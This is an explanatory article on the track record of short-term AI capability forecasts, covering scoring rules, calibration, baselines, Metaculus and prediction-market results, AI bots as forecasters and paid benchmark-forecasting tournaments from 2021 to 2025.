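# How accurate short-term forecasts of AI capabilities have been, and where their accuracy runs out

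## How forecasts of AI progress are made and scored

A forecast of AI progress is a claim about how capable AI systems will be on some date, or when they will reach some level of capability. Such forecasts have looked ahead anywhere from a few weeks to most of a century, but only those that fall due within a year or two resolve in large enough numbers for anyone to check them properly. For example, a forecast of next December's best score on a programming test can be checked by January. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that forecasts of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level) have no track record, since the event had not happened when they wrote.

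Most short-term forecasts concern benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score AI systems, usually by the percentage of tasks solved. The best score any system has reached by a given date is the state of the art. MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects that appeared in 2020, shows the usual life cycle. Sarma and colleagues recount that the language model GPT-3 scored about 43% at the start, compared with roughly 90% for human experts, and that GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. Scores then flattened near the top, which is called saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) treats separating the leading models as the whole purpose of a benchmark, and a saturated benchmark no longer does this. Developers eventually stop reporting scores on it. For example, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found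 no MMLU score in the reports on GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with no fixed maximum. METR task length is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% or 80% success. METR calls this the "time horizon", which is unrelated to how far ahead a forecast looks.

The forecasters include AI researchers, hobbyists, company executives and analysts who fit curves to past scores. Some are superforecasters, generalists with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give superforecasters relative to AI researchers.

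### Questions and their resolution

Questions come in three forms, and Metaculus' *FAQ* gives examples of each (Metaculus is a public website where thousands of people post probabilities for future events). For an imaginary benchmark B they would look like this:

- Yes or no by a date: "Will any AI system score above 90% on B before 1 January 2028?" The forecast is a single probability.
- A number on a date: "What will the best score on B be on 31 December 2027?" The forecast is a probability distribution over scores.
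- The date of an event: "When will a system first score above 90% on B?" The forecast is a distribution over dates, often with some probability set aside for "later than the end of the range".

To resolve a question is to settle it by its stated criteria, which Metaculus compares to a legal contract. The outcome of a benchmark question can depend on whether unreleased models count, how many attempts a model gets at each task, whether it may search the web, and what happens if the benchmark's maintainers correct the answer key halfway through the year. Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when the facts remain unclear, and "annuls" it when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. Neither kind receives a score, so neither counts in the forecasting record.

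Precise criteria also narrow what a forecast covers. A forecasting website cannot resolve "Has AGI arrived?", so it substitutes a list of checkable feats. Sarma and colleagues argue that such a list is easier to satisfy than the broad idea and so probably yields earlier dates. Benchmark forecasts have a similar limitation on a smaller scale. Someone who correctly forecasts that a model will score 90% on a benchmark may still be badly wrong about what it can do in an office.

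### The horizon

The horizon is the time between making a forecast and learning its outcome. It can be measured wrongly because a question opens, closes to new forecasts and resolves on different dates, and Metaculus lets a question close long before it resolves.

Suppose a yes-or-no question opens on 1 January, closes on 30 June and resolves yes on 31 December. The crowd's forecast is 40% until the end of March and 70% from then until the close. A forecast made on 1 January has a horizon of twelve months, and one made on 30 June has a horizon of six. An analyst who measures the horizon from the closing date will assign six months to every forecast on the question, including the 40% forecast from January.

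Measured accuracy also depends on which forecast is scored. Squaring the gap between each probability and the outcome (1 for yes) gives 0.36 for the January forecast and 0.09 for the June one. Metaculus has also reported a time-weighted average, which weights each forecast by how long it stood and is about 0.225 here. All three scores fairly describe the same crowd on the same question, though the worst is four times the best.

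Scoring a batch of deadline questions before all of them have resolved can also bias the results. A question like "Will X happen before 2030?" can resolve early only as yes, because a no can't be confirmed until the deadline. An analyst who looks only at the questions resolved by the halfway point will find too many events that happened, and the forecasters will look more cautious than they will once the remaining questions resolve.

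Long and short horizons also attract different questions. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav calls the horizon "range" and separates comparisons among forecasts on one question from comparisons among different questions. The two can give opposite results, because forecasts on any single question may improve as its date approaches while long-horizon questions are easier as a group. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* identifies this as a likely case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

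### Three scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The obvious rule, which gives forecasters a score equal to the probability they assigned to what happened, rewards exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* demonstrates this with a fair die. A forecaster who honestly gives 17% to rolling a six scores 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% scores 0.80. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule "proper" if no forecast does better, in expectation, than the one the forecaster believes, and "strictly proper" if every other forecast does worse. The Brier score, the log score and the CRPS are strictly proper under ordinary conditions.

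**Brier score.** With p for the stated probability and o for the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no),

Brier score = (p − o)²

averaged over all questions. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to a system passing 90% on B this year. If one does, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04; if none does, it is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. Gneiting and Raftery use an older form that adds up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure, so readers should check which form they have in front of them before comparing two studies.

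**Log score.** With q for the probability given to what actually happened,

log score = ln(q)

and higher is better, with 0 as the maximum on a yes-or-no question. The same 80% forecast scores ln(0.8) = −0.22 if a system passes and ln(0.2) = −1.61 if none does. The rule is savage at the extremes. Going from 99% to 99.9%, in Metaculus's own example, gains a correct forecaster 0.009 and costs a mistaken one 2.3. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity, and no amount of later success repairs the average. Metaculus avoids this by keeping yes-or-no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%. For questions with a numerical answer, q becomes the height of the forecast's probability density at the true value, and the score can then rise above 0.

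**CRPS.** The continuous ranked probability score extends the Brier score to a whole distribution over a number. Rescale the allowed range to run from 0 to 1, let F(x) be the forecast probability that the answer is x or less, and let o be the answer. Then

CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1{o ≤ x})² dx

where 1{o ≤ x} equals 1 if the answer is at or below x and 0 otherwise. In words: turn the number into endless yes-or-no questions ("Is the answer at most 61%? At most 62%?"), take the Brier score of each, and average.

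If a forecaster puts half the probability on a score of exactly 60% and half on exactly 80%, and the true score is 70%, the CRPS is 0.05. Below 60% and above 80%, the forecast is certain and correct, so the error is zero. Between 60% and 80%, the forecast's cumulative probability is 0.5 where the truth is 0 or 1. That is a squared error of 0.25 across a fifth of the range, and 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. If the true score were 90%, the stretch from 80% to 90% would add a squared error of 1 across a tenth of the range, and the CRPS would be 0.15. Lower is better. For a forecast of a single value, the CRPS is the distance between forecast and answer, as Gneiting and Raftery note, so a bare "60%" can be compared with a full distribution.

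The choice between log score and CRPS matters most after a surprise. Suppose a forecaster spreads all the probability evenly between 60% and 80%. Metaculus adds a uniform layer of height 0.01 to every numerical forecast, so an outcome of either 81% or 95% gives a log score of about ln(0.01) = −4.6. The CRPS penalty is 0.08 for 81% and 0.22 for 95%. Because only the CRPS gives credit for near misses, two crowds can swap places in a ranking depending on which score the analyst picks.

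### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

Calibration by itself is easy to achieve. If 41% of a set of questions resolve yes, someone who answers 41% to each of them is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about any particular question. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* gives the Brier score of this strategy as 0.242, slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50%. Gneiting and Raftery call the missing quality "sharpness", which is how concentrated the forecasts are. The aim is to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

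A calibrated forecaster who gives an event probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for a 90% forecast, 0.16 for an 80% forecast and 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Raw scores therefore depend on both the forecaster's ability and the difficulty of the questions, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only on exactly the same set of questions.

It can take hundreds of questions to show that one forecaster is better than another. Suppose events of some type happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.01 per question on average, but on any single question it is either 0.07 better or 0.13 worse, depending on the outcome. It takes about 340 independent questions for the expected advantage to reach twice its standard error. AI questions are also seldom independent, since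 one unexpectedly strong model can settle a dozen of them at once.

For numerical forecasts the equivalent check uses percentiles. An outcome's percentile, F(o), is the share of the forecast distribution at or below it. If a forecast had its median at 70% and its 90th percentile at 80%, and the true score was 84%, the outcome fell above the 90th percentile. This should happen to a calibrated forecaster one time in ten, so a single case proves little. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's percentiles should be spread evenly across the scale. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes plotting them as a histogram to check this. A pile at the high end means the forecasts were too low. Piles at both ends mean the distributions were too narrow, and a hump in the middle means they were too wide.

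### Skill, and skill against what

A CRPS of 0.07 is good or bad only in comparison with something. Skill is the proportional reduction in error relative to a named baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecast error ÷ baseline error)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one no better than the baseline has a skill of 0, and a worse one has negative skill. The skill formula is the general one in Gneiting and Raftery, simplified for scores whose best value is zero. They average scores over all questions before dividing, because otherwise a single question on which the baseline was almost exactly right would dominate the result. They also warn that skill is generally not a proper score even when the underlying scoring rule is, although for the Brier score the benefit of gaming it fades as the number of questions grows.

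A baseline is a forecast that needs no judgment. Three of them matter for AI:

- The uninformed forecast gives 50% to a yes-or-no question, or equal probability to every value in the allowed range.
- The no-change forecast repeats today's value.
- Trend extrapolation continues the recent rate of change to the resolution date.

Suppose the score on benchmark B was 16% a year ago and is 40% today. A forecaster predicts it will reach 55% in a year, and it reaches 62%.

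| Baseline | Its forecast | Its error (CRPS, in points) | Skill of the 55% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | evenly spread, 0–100% | 9.8 | 0.28 |
| No-change | 40% | 22 | 0.68 |
| Trend extrapolation | 64% | 2 | −2.5 |

The forecaster's error is 7 points in every row, so how good the forecast looks depends on the baseline. That error is two thirds smaller than one baseline's, but larger than the error from extending a straight line through past results.

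Metaculus calls its flat baseline "pretty easy to beat", and because AI scores change so quickly, a no-change forecast is often no harder to beat. Trend extrapolation is a more demanding comparison, but its result depends on which period counts as "recent". If B gained 12 of its 24 points in the last three months, continuing that quarter's pace gives 88%, an error of 26 points, and the 55% forecast then has a skill of 0.73. An analyst who chooses the period after seeing the outcome can reach nearly any verdict on a forecast.

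The no-change forecast has to be adapted for yes-or-no questions because it gives 0% to any threshold that no system has yet crossed, and the log score penalizes a 0% forecast infinitely if the event happens. For "will it happen by this date?" questions, *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* considers a probability that falls linearly to zero as the deadline nears.

### The predicted share of the gain

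Many AI forecasts come as single numbers with no distribution around them, and for these a simple ratio is handy:

predicted share of the gain = (forecast − start) ÷ (actual − start)

where "start" is the score at the time of forecasting. In the example above it is (55 − 40) ÷ (62 − 40) = 0.68, so the forecaster foresaw about two thirds of the improvement. The match with the skill of 0.68 against the no-change forecast is no accident: the two are identical whenever the forecast lies between the start and the actual value. They part company once the forecast overshoots. A forecast of 80% would have had a predicted share of 1.82 and a skill of only 0.18.

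The ratio is misleading near a benchmark's ceiling, partly because the denominator gets so small. If B starts at 94% and ends at 96%, a forecast of 95% has a share of 0.5 and misses by one point, while a forecast of 98% has a share of 2 and misses by two points. If B instead rises from 20% to 60%, a forecast of 40% also has a share of 0.5 but misses by 20 points.

The ceiling on scores can also make a forecast look more accurate than it was. Suppose B starts at 60%, the forecast is 90%, and the actual score is 98%. The predicted share is a respectable 0.79, even though the forecast implied a failure rate of 10%, five times the actual 2%.

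## Resolved questions on Metaculus and prediction markets

Between July 2021 and July 2023, four analyses scored the AI questions that had resolved on Metaculus. Their samples overlap, but they scored different forecasts and reached somewhat different conclusions. Metaculus computes two summary forecasts for every question, and the analyses differed partly in which they scored. The Community Prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to people with good records and then "extremises" the result, moving it away from the middle to correct for known biases in human judgment.

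### The first count, in 2021

Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, collected all 259 AI questions on Metaculus, of which 64 could be scored. He scored the community forecast from a quarter of the way between each question's opening and close, so forecasts from the last days, when the answer is often obvious, couldn't inflate the crowd's measured accuracy.

Of the 64 questions, 41 were about whether a development would happen by a certain date, typically within a few months. The crowd's probabilities added up to about 17.5 expected events, and 11 happened. If those probabilities had been right and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would have been only 2.5%. But the outcomes of AI questions are correlated, and the more cautious quarter of forecasters expected only 13.7 events, so 11 is unremarkable. Dillon called the evidence that the crowd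 expected too much progress weak and inconclusive, which seems right. The crowd's Brier score was 0.203. A forecaster who knew in advance that 11 of the events would happen, but not which ones, and gave all 41 a probability of 27% would have scored 0.196.

On the 16 numerical questions, the crowd did not lean either way, since progress was faster than it forecast on eight and slower on eight. But its distributions were too narrow. A calibrated crowd would have had about eight of the 16 answers fall in the middle half of its distribution, and only two did. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would get two or fewer about once in 480 tries, so this is much stronger evidence of overconfidence than the yes-or-no questions are of optimism. Both answers that landed in the middle half were counts of research papers.

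The remaining seven questions asked when something would happen, and six of the events came earlier than forecast. This sample favors early events because they resolve first, and 34 other date questions were still open. Dillon therefore counted how many date questions should have resolved by then. The crowd had given five of them at least a 75% chance of resolving, and two of those five had. Some of the open questions were overdue for resolution. The person who wrote many of them told Dillon that up to 40 would be settled within weeks, but eighteen months later this had not happened.

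### The dispute over "near chance"

In March 2023 another forecaster pointed out that the community's Brier score in Metaculus's "artificial intelligence" category was 0.237, barely better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% on every question. Metaculus (2023) replied in May with *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, which also covered its other AI categories. The larger set had 64 yes-or-no questions with 10,497 forecasts and 88 numerical questions with 13,683 forecasts. Each score is a time-weighted average. The skill figures below are derived from Metaculus's scores.

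| Forecast | Brier score, yes-or-no | Skill | CRPS, numerical | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.17 | 0.096 | 0.44 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.27 | 0.103 | 0.40 |
| Uninformed | 0.25 | 0 | 0.172 | 0 |

Metaculus gave two reasons not to call a Brier score of 0.207 "near chance". First, random guessing would hardly ever score that well over 64 questions, because someone who enters random probabilities averages 0.33, with a standard error of about 0.04. Second, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster averages worse than 0.207 on questions whose probability lies between about 30% and 70%. When Metaculus simulated outcomes from the crowd's own probabilities, which made the crowd calibrated by construction, the crowd still scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs.

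Both arguments hold, but neither makes the advantage large. A calibrated forecaster who said 71% or 29% to every question would also score about 0.207. And 50% is a soft target, because most AI questions resolve no. In the critic's smaller sample 36.5% of the yes-or-no questions resolved yes, and giving 36.5% to every question would have scored 0.232. Against that figure a score of 0.207 has a skill of 0.11. (The two samples differ, so this is only a rough guide.)

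In the critic's category, measured accuracy also depends heavily on which summary of the forecasts one scores. Six months before resolution, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.240 on 21 questions, which is close to chance. The Metaculus Prediction, which weights forecasters by their records, scored 0.119 on the same questions. Twenty-one questions are too few to show that this weighting halves the error.

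The numerical questions look much better, with a skill of 0.44, and Metaculus found less than one chance in a thousand that the crowd beat the uninformed forecast by luck. But the uninformed forecast is easy to beat on questions like these. If the best score on a benchmark is 60% and the allowed range is 0 to 100%, the uninformed forecast puts 60% of its probability on scores below the current record, which can't fall. Anyone who looks up the current score can do much better. Metaculus didn't compare the crowd with a no-change forecast or a trend extrapolation, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the 0.44 came from knowing the current values and how much from predicting how they would change.

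Extremising helped on yes-or-no questions and slightly hurt on numerical ones. Metaculus told a reader that the community was already overconfident on its worst numerical AI questions, and that extremising made this worse. Dillon had found the same overconfidence two years earlier.

Many of these questions were only loosely about what AI can do. The categories included company funding, legislation, export bans and the popularity of research fields. Metaculus warned that good average performance across them doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question.

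### The Open Philanthropy tournament

The main advance of *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) was to split the questions by subject. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus in 2019, with prize money and horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously. These fell into four groups: the best scores on machine-learning benchmarks, computing hardware, counts of new papers in various subfields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. Prieto scored the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed.

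With all 69 questions pooled, he found no bias. The percentiles at which the answers fell were spread evenly enough to pass a standard test. At this sample size, however, the test detects a problem only if the observed share of answers below some percentile differs from the expected share by at least about 16 percentage points. It also misses opposing biases that cancel out, as they did here. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated hardware and paper counts. They may also have overestimated economic indicators, though that result could be due to chance. The difference between benchmarks and the other groups was statistically significant, though this was less certain for economics.

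Prieto suggested that AI may be improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while the attention it gets and its effects on the world lag behind, but he also gave reasons to doubt this. Some of the hardware questions concerned the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and in some cases had no graphics chips. Paper counts over six months may depend on when conference deadlines fall. In the comments on his post, Prieto added that the biggest hardware misses came from a spike in the price of graphics chips, which he attributed to pandemic supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners. The hardware result may therefore mostly reflect a few unusual years in the chip market, though the benchmark result is still some evidence about AI progress.

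The average log score was 0.701, against 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. This base-2 log score compares the forecast with a flat distribution, so zero means no better than uninformed. On a scale from 0 to 100, a flat distribution puts 1% of its probability on each point. A score of 0.701 corresponds to putting about 1.6% on the correct point, and 2.17 to about 4.5%. Forecasts on an earlier set of Metaculus questions on AI, from late 2019 and early 2020, had scored 1.766 with top forecasters and AI safety experts taking part, but only 11 of the numerical questions in that set had resolved.

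About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat the flat distribution. Prieto concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance". He found no common cause behind the largest misses, and they weren't due to a paper appearing the day before the deadline. When the crowd expected too much progress, the answer fell below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. For a calibrated crowd, answers fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

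In a comment on Prieto's post, Peter Mühlbacher, a research scientist at Metaculus, objected to the comparison with the rest of the site. He wrote that many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. Forecasts at the close of these questions were therefore made much further in advance than those at the close of a typical question. Mühlbacher preferred scores averaged over time, though he expected them to give a similar picture overall. Prieto hadn't checked the typical gap between close and resolution and agreed that the caveat mattered. The objection considerably weakens the contrast between 0.701 and 2.17, but it doesn't affect the finding about benchmarks, which compares questions inside the tournament.

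Mühlbacher also thought the 70% figure was easy to misread. For the total of two dice, a perfect forecast gives 5 through 9 more probability than a flat distribution over the 11 possible totals does, and gives the other totals less. A total of 5 through 9 comes up two times in three, so the perfect forecaster "beats chance" only 67% of the time. Prieto replied that anyone who knows the dice are fair should use that knowledge as the baseline, and that he had assumed nothing better than a flat distribution was available for these AI questions. That assumption seems too generous to the crowd, at least for benchmarks, because past scores were public.

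### What 69 questions could show about the horizon

Prieto also tested whether forecasts with longer horizons scored worse, and found no evidence that they did. He fitted a straight line to the log scores against the time between a question's close and its resolution. The 95% interval for the slope ran from −0.002 to 0.002, whether or not he controlled for the question's subject.

This estimate is close to zero but imprecise. Prieto doesn't state the unit of time, but it must be days, because the middle half of the scores spans 1.7, and 69 scores that scattered could not give a monthly or yearly slope to within 0.002. A margin of 0.002 a day comes to 0.73 over a year, slightly more than the crowd's 0.70 advantage over the uninformed forecast. So the result is compatible with the crowd losing all of that advantage when the horizon grows by one year, and also with it doubling its score.

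An interval of ±0.73 implies a standard error of about 0.37. For the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the effect would have to be at least about 2.8 standard errors. That is a drop of roughly one point a year, which is more than the average score itself. The study would usually have missed a smaller decline, such as 0.3 a year. "No detectable effect of horizon" is an accurate description of the result, but it is very weak evidence that accuracy doesn't fall as the horizon lengthens.

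### Scores since 2023

Most of the tournament's forecasts came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared or soon afterwards, so they cover a period of slower progress. In August 2023 Mühlbacher asked Prieto how likely forecasters were to keep underestimating benchmark results. Prieto was about 80% sure that the underestimation had been real up to then, but he suspected that forecasters, like him, had since become more bullish. Metaculus made this a forecasting question about the average percentile at which future benchmark results would fall, with anything above 0.5 meaning continued underestimation. Metaculus does not appear to have published a result.

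The largest AI-specific record from recent years comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability. On Manifold, users write the questions and bet play money. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* scored the site's resolved yes-or-no markets by topic at three moments. It measured skill against a baseline that assigns each market the share of markets in its topic that resolved yes, which is 31.8% for AI.

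| Topic | Markets | Skill 3 days after opening | Skill at midpoint | Skill 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,215 | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| AI safety | 464 | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |
| US politics | 6,146 | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |

New AI markets contain some information, though less than new markets on US politics. The difference almost disappears by the last days. The AI figures translate into Brier scores of about 0.18 soon after opening, 0.15 at the midpoint and 0.08 in the last days. Relative to a constant 50% forecast, the baseline Metaculus used, the skill scores are 0.28 soon after opening and 0.40 at the midpoint. Both are higher than the Metaculus community's 0.17, but the questions were different, so the comparison can't show which crowd was better.

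The Manifold figures also have a flaw that readers of the post pointed out. The analysis left out markets that lasted less than a week or attracted fewer than three traders, and nobody can know either fact when making a forecast. Nobody can know a market's midpoint in advance either, because it depends on when the market ends. If a market asks whether something will happen before 2028 and it happens in March 2026, the midpoint is calculated from the March date. The post's author accepted the criticism about the filters and planned to withdraw the post while looking for a fix, which turned out to be hard. This affects the first column least, so that column is the one to rely on, if any is.

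Across all topics, new Manifold markets overestimated the chance of yes by about 8 percentage points. Forecasts on Dillon's yes-or-no questions had also been too high, by 16 points. These results are consistent with Prieto's finding that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, because the two kinds of question differ. People write yes-or-no questions about striking events, most of which don't happen by the date in the question. Benchmark questions are about how far a score will move, and scores nearly always rise.

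Real-money prediction markets have added little to the record of AI forecasts. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) counted only some dozens of AI markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest real-money sites, with $25 million in total trades. Most ask which company will have the top model on a given date. Kalshi settles its weekly version by a ranking on the website Arena, which is based on users' votes rather than scores on tasks. The article's author, who runs a company that sells AI forecasts, judged these markets too short-term and too poorly measured to help anyone make decisions. The article assesses accuracy for AI, wars, tariffs and interest rates together, so it doesn't show how accurate the AI markets were.

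Other studies of these sites also lack a separate score for AI questions. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) examined calibration by subject but grouped technology launches with celebrity events and memes in an "Other" class, which made up 42.5% of Polymarket's markets. The closest to an AI score is in Servan-Schreiber (2026), *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*. Hypermind is a competitor, but the report draws on independent data. In a combined class of science, technology and health, the Brier score at the midpoint was 0.103 on Polymarket and 0.192 on Kalshi. Each score is based on fewer than 40 markets, the two sets of questions differ, and the share about AI is unknown.

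### AI systems as forecasters of AI progress

AI systems now make many forecasts themselves. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, which covers questions that resolved between January and May 2026, a team of the ten best bots faced ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots trailed by 1.25 points a question, a gap well within what chance could produce, compared with 20 points a year earlier. This means the probability they gave to the actual outcome was roughly 1% lower than the professionals', compared with 18% lower the year before. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* also judged the best bots and the best humans too close to tell apart. The Metaculus tournament included questions about AI but didn't score them separately, and the examples it gives are about companies rather than capabilities, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing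 by mid-March.

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into forecasting questions for six models, and reported the results for AI separately. Of these advances, 1,141 were in AI, including new benchmark records. The models predicted the timing of AI advances more accurately than that of advances in other fields. Their average timing score for AI was 0.481, equivalent to a constant error of about seven months, compared with 13 months in biology and 16 in chemistry.

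On yes-or-no questions, the models did no better than chance in AI or any other field. But the researchers wrote these questions by taking a real result, sometimes altering its details, and asking whether it would be achieved. Telling a real finding from an altered one is a different skill from judging whether a benchmark score will pass 90% by December.

Across all fields, every model's predicted dates were too late on average, partly because the test included only advances that had already happened. For a model whose training data ended in August 2025, the latest possible correct date was March 2026, so its predictions could be at most seven months too early but any number of years too late. Even a sensible forecaster's dates would be too late on average under those conditions.

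One question from the study avoids this problem, because nobody knew the answer when the models replied. In April 2026 the record on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of AI agents operating a computer, was 79.6%, and Wu and colleagues asked the models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. This is only one question, but the models erred in the same direction as Metaculus's forecasters did on benchmarks in the early 2020s.

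The same study compared people with GPT-4o on 100 AI advances, giving both the same background material. The people answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for the model, and also predicted dates more accurately. Many of the events had already happened when the people took part, so memory may have helped them, although they were told to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o was about two years old by then, so its result is weak evidence about the bots that nearly matched the professionals in 2026.

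## Paid tournaments on benchmark scores, 2021 to 2025

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, opened a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. Forecasters on Hypermind, a site that pays for accurate predictions, estimated the best score on each benchmark at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. A year later, experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered questions about two of the same benchmarks. Prieto found that Metaculus forecasts of benchmark scores were too low on average. These two contests show how large the errors were on particular benchmarks, and provide some evidence on whether forecasters learned from the first miss.

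### The June 2022 round

Two of the four benchmarks were MMLU, a test of knowledge, and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that Steinhardt's own group had released. The other two test vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in short videos, and Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether it can classify small pictures that an attacker has altered to fool it. The contest also had two questions about computing power, which Steinhardt left out of his evaluation.

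Entrants gave a probability distribution for each score. The table compares the crowd's central forecasts, made about ten months ahead, with the outcomes.

| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Actual | Actual minus forecast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |

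When the contest opened, the records were 6.9% on MATH and just under 50% on MMLU. The crowd therefore predicted about 13% of the gain on MATH and about 40% of the gain on MMLU. Both results fell outside its 90% intervals, while the two vision results fell inside. With four independent questions, a calibrated crowd would miss two or more of its 90% intervals about one time in twenty. These questions weren't independent, since advances in large language models raised both MATH and MMLU scores, so two misses in four are only weak evidence of poor calibration. Both results were also far out in the upper tail of the crowd's forecasts, which is stronger evidence.

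The MATH figure also depends on a coincidence. Google published the 50.3% result, from its model Minerva, on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited a day, the crowd would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. But the delay would have helped only that one forecast. The crowd's 2021 forecast for June 2023 was 21%, and the actual score was 69.6%. Its forecast for June 2025 was 52%, which Minerva nearly reached three years early.

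Adversarial CIFAR-10, the only benchmark that measured robustness, was also the only one to fall short of the forecast. This worried Steinhardt, who saw it as a sign that capabilities were advancing faster than safety. A single shortfall of 3.8 points, within the forecast range, is weak evidence for that.

### Whether better forecasters would have done better

Steinhardt considered three excuses for the crowd, the first of which was money. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes over the four years, or by his calculation roughly $20 per entrant for each yearly question. The 2022 figure was probably lower, because Hypermind set aside only $3,000 of the $30,000 total for that year. Split evenly over six questions and 60 to 70 entrants, that comes to about $8. The prizes were also zero-sum, so entrants had a reason to keep good arguments to themselves.

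Second, Hypermind's interface capped how wide a distribution could be, and one experienced forecaster complained about this in his notes on MMLU. He later estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result without the cap. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the cap. The cap may therefore explain part of the MMLU miss, but hardly any of the MATH miss.

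The third was skill, since Hypermind's entrants may not have been good at questions about AI. Steinhardt had some evidence on this. He had separately paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. They worked at a high hourly rate and used software that accepted any distribution. They gave about a 25% chance that the MATH score would reach 50.3% by 2026, and Minerva reached it in 2022. They gave no figure for 2022, but their probability for that year can't sensibly have been higher.

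Samotsvety's forecast was also more cautious than that of Hypermind's crowd, which expected 52% by 2025. Samotsvety's median for a year later was below 50.3%. The forecaster who had complained about the interface also expected slower progress than the crowd on both MATH and MMLU. So did Steinhardt, who had written in 2021 that he would be "pretty impressed" by a system that solved more than half of the MATH problems. When his group released the benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because models were so far from solving it. The crowd's forecasts were too low, and better pay and more knowledge of AI did not produce higher ones here.

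Steinhardt concluded that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the crowd, though he admitted that nobody had recorded researchers' predictions in advance. A year later he partly changed his mind.

One reader of his evaluation argued that the forecasts should at least have been wider. Researchers had tried only a few models on MATH by then, and scores on an earlier language benchmark, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. The reader thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, but conceded that this was easy to say afterwards. The LAMBADA figures were available in 2021, so a forecaster who looked up how scores on other new benchmarks had changed could have found a jump almost exactly the size of the one that followed on MATH.

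### The June 2023 round

Steinhardt published his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU on 17 July 2022. By 30 June 2023 the records were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, so his median was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. Metaculus's crowd gave similar but slightly higher forecasts on the same day, and Steinhardt judged that it did a little better than he did. Two answers near the middle are a good result but not strong evidence of calibration, because a calibrated forecaster gets both answers in the middle half of the distribution one time in four, and someone whose distributions are too wide does so more often.

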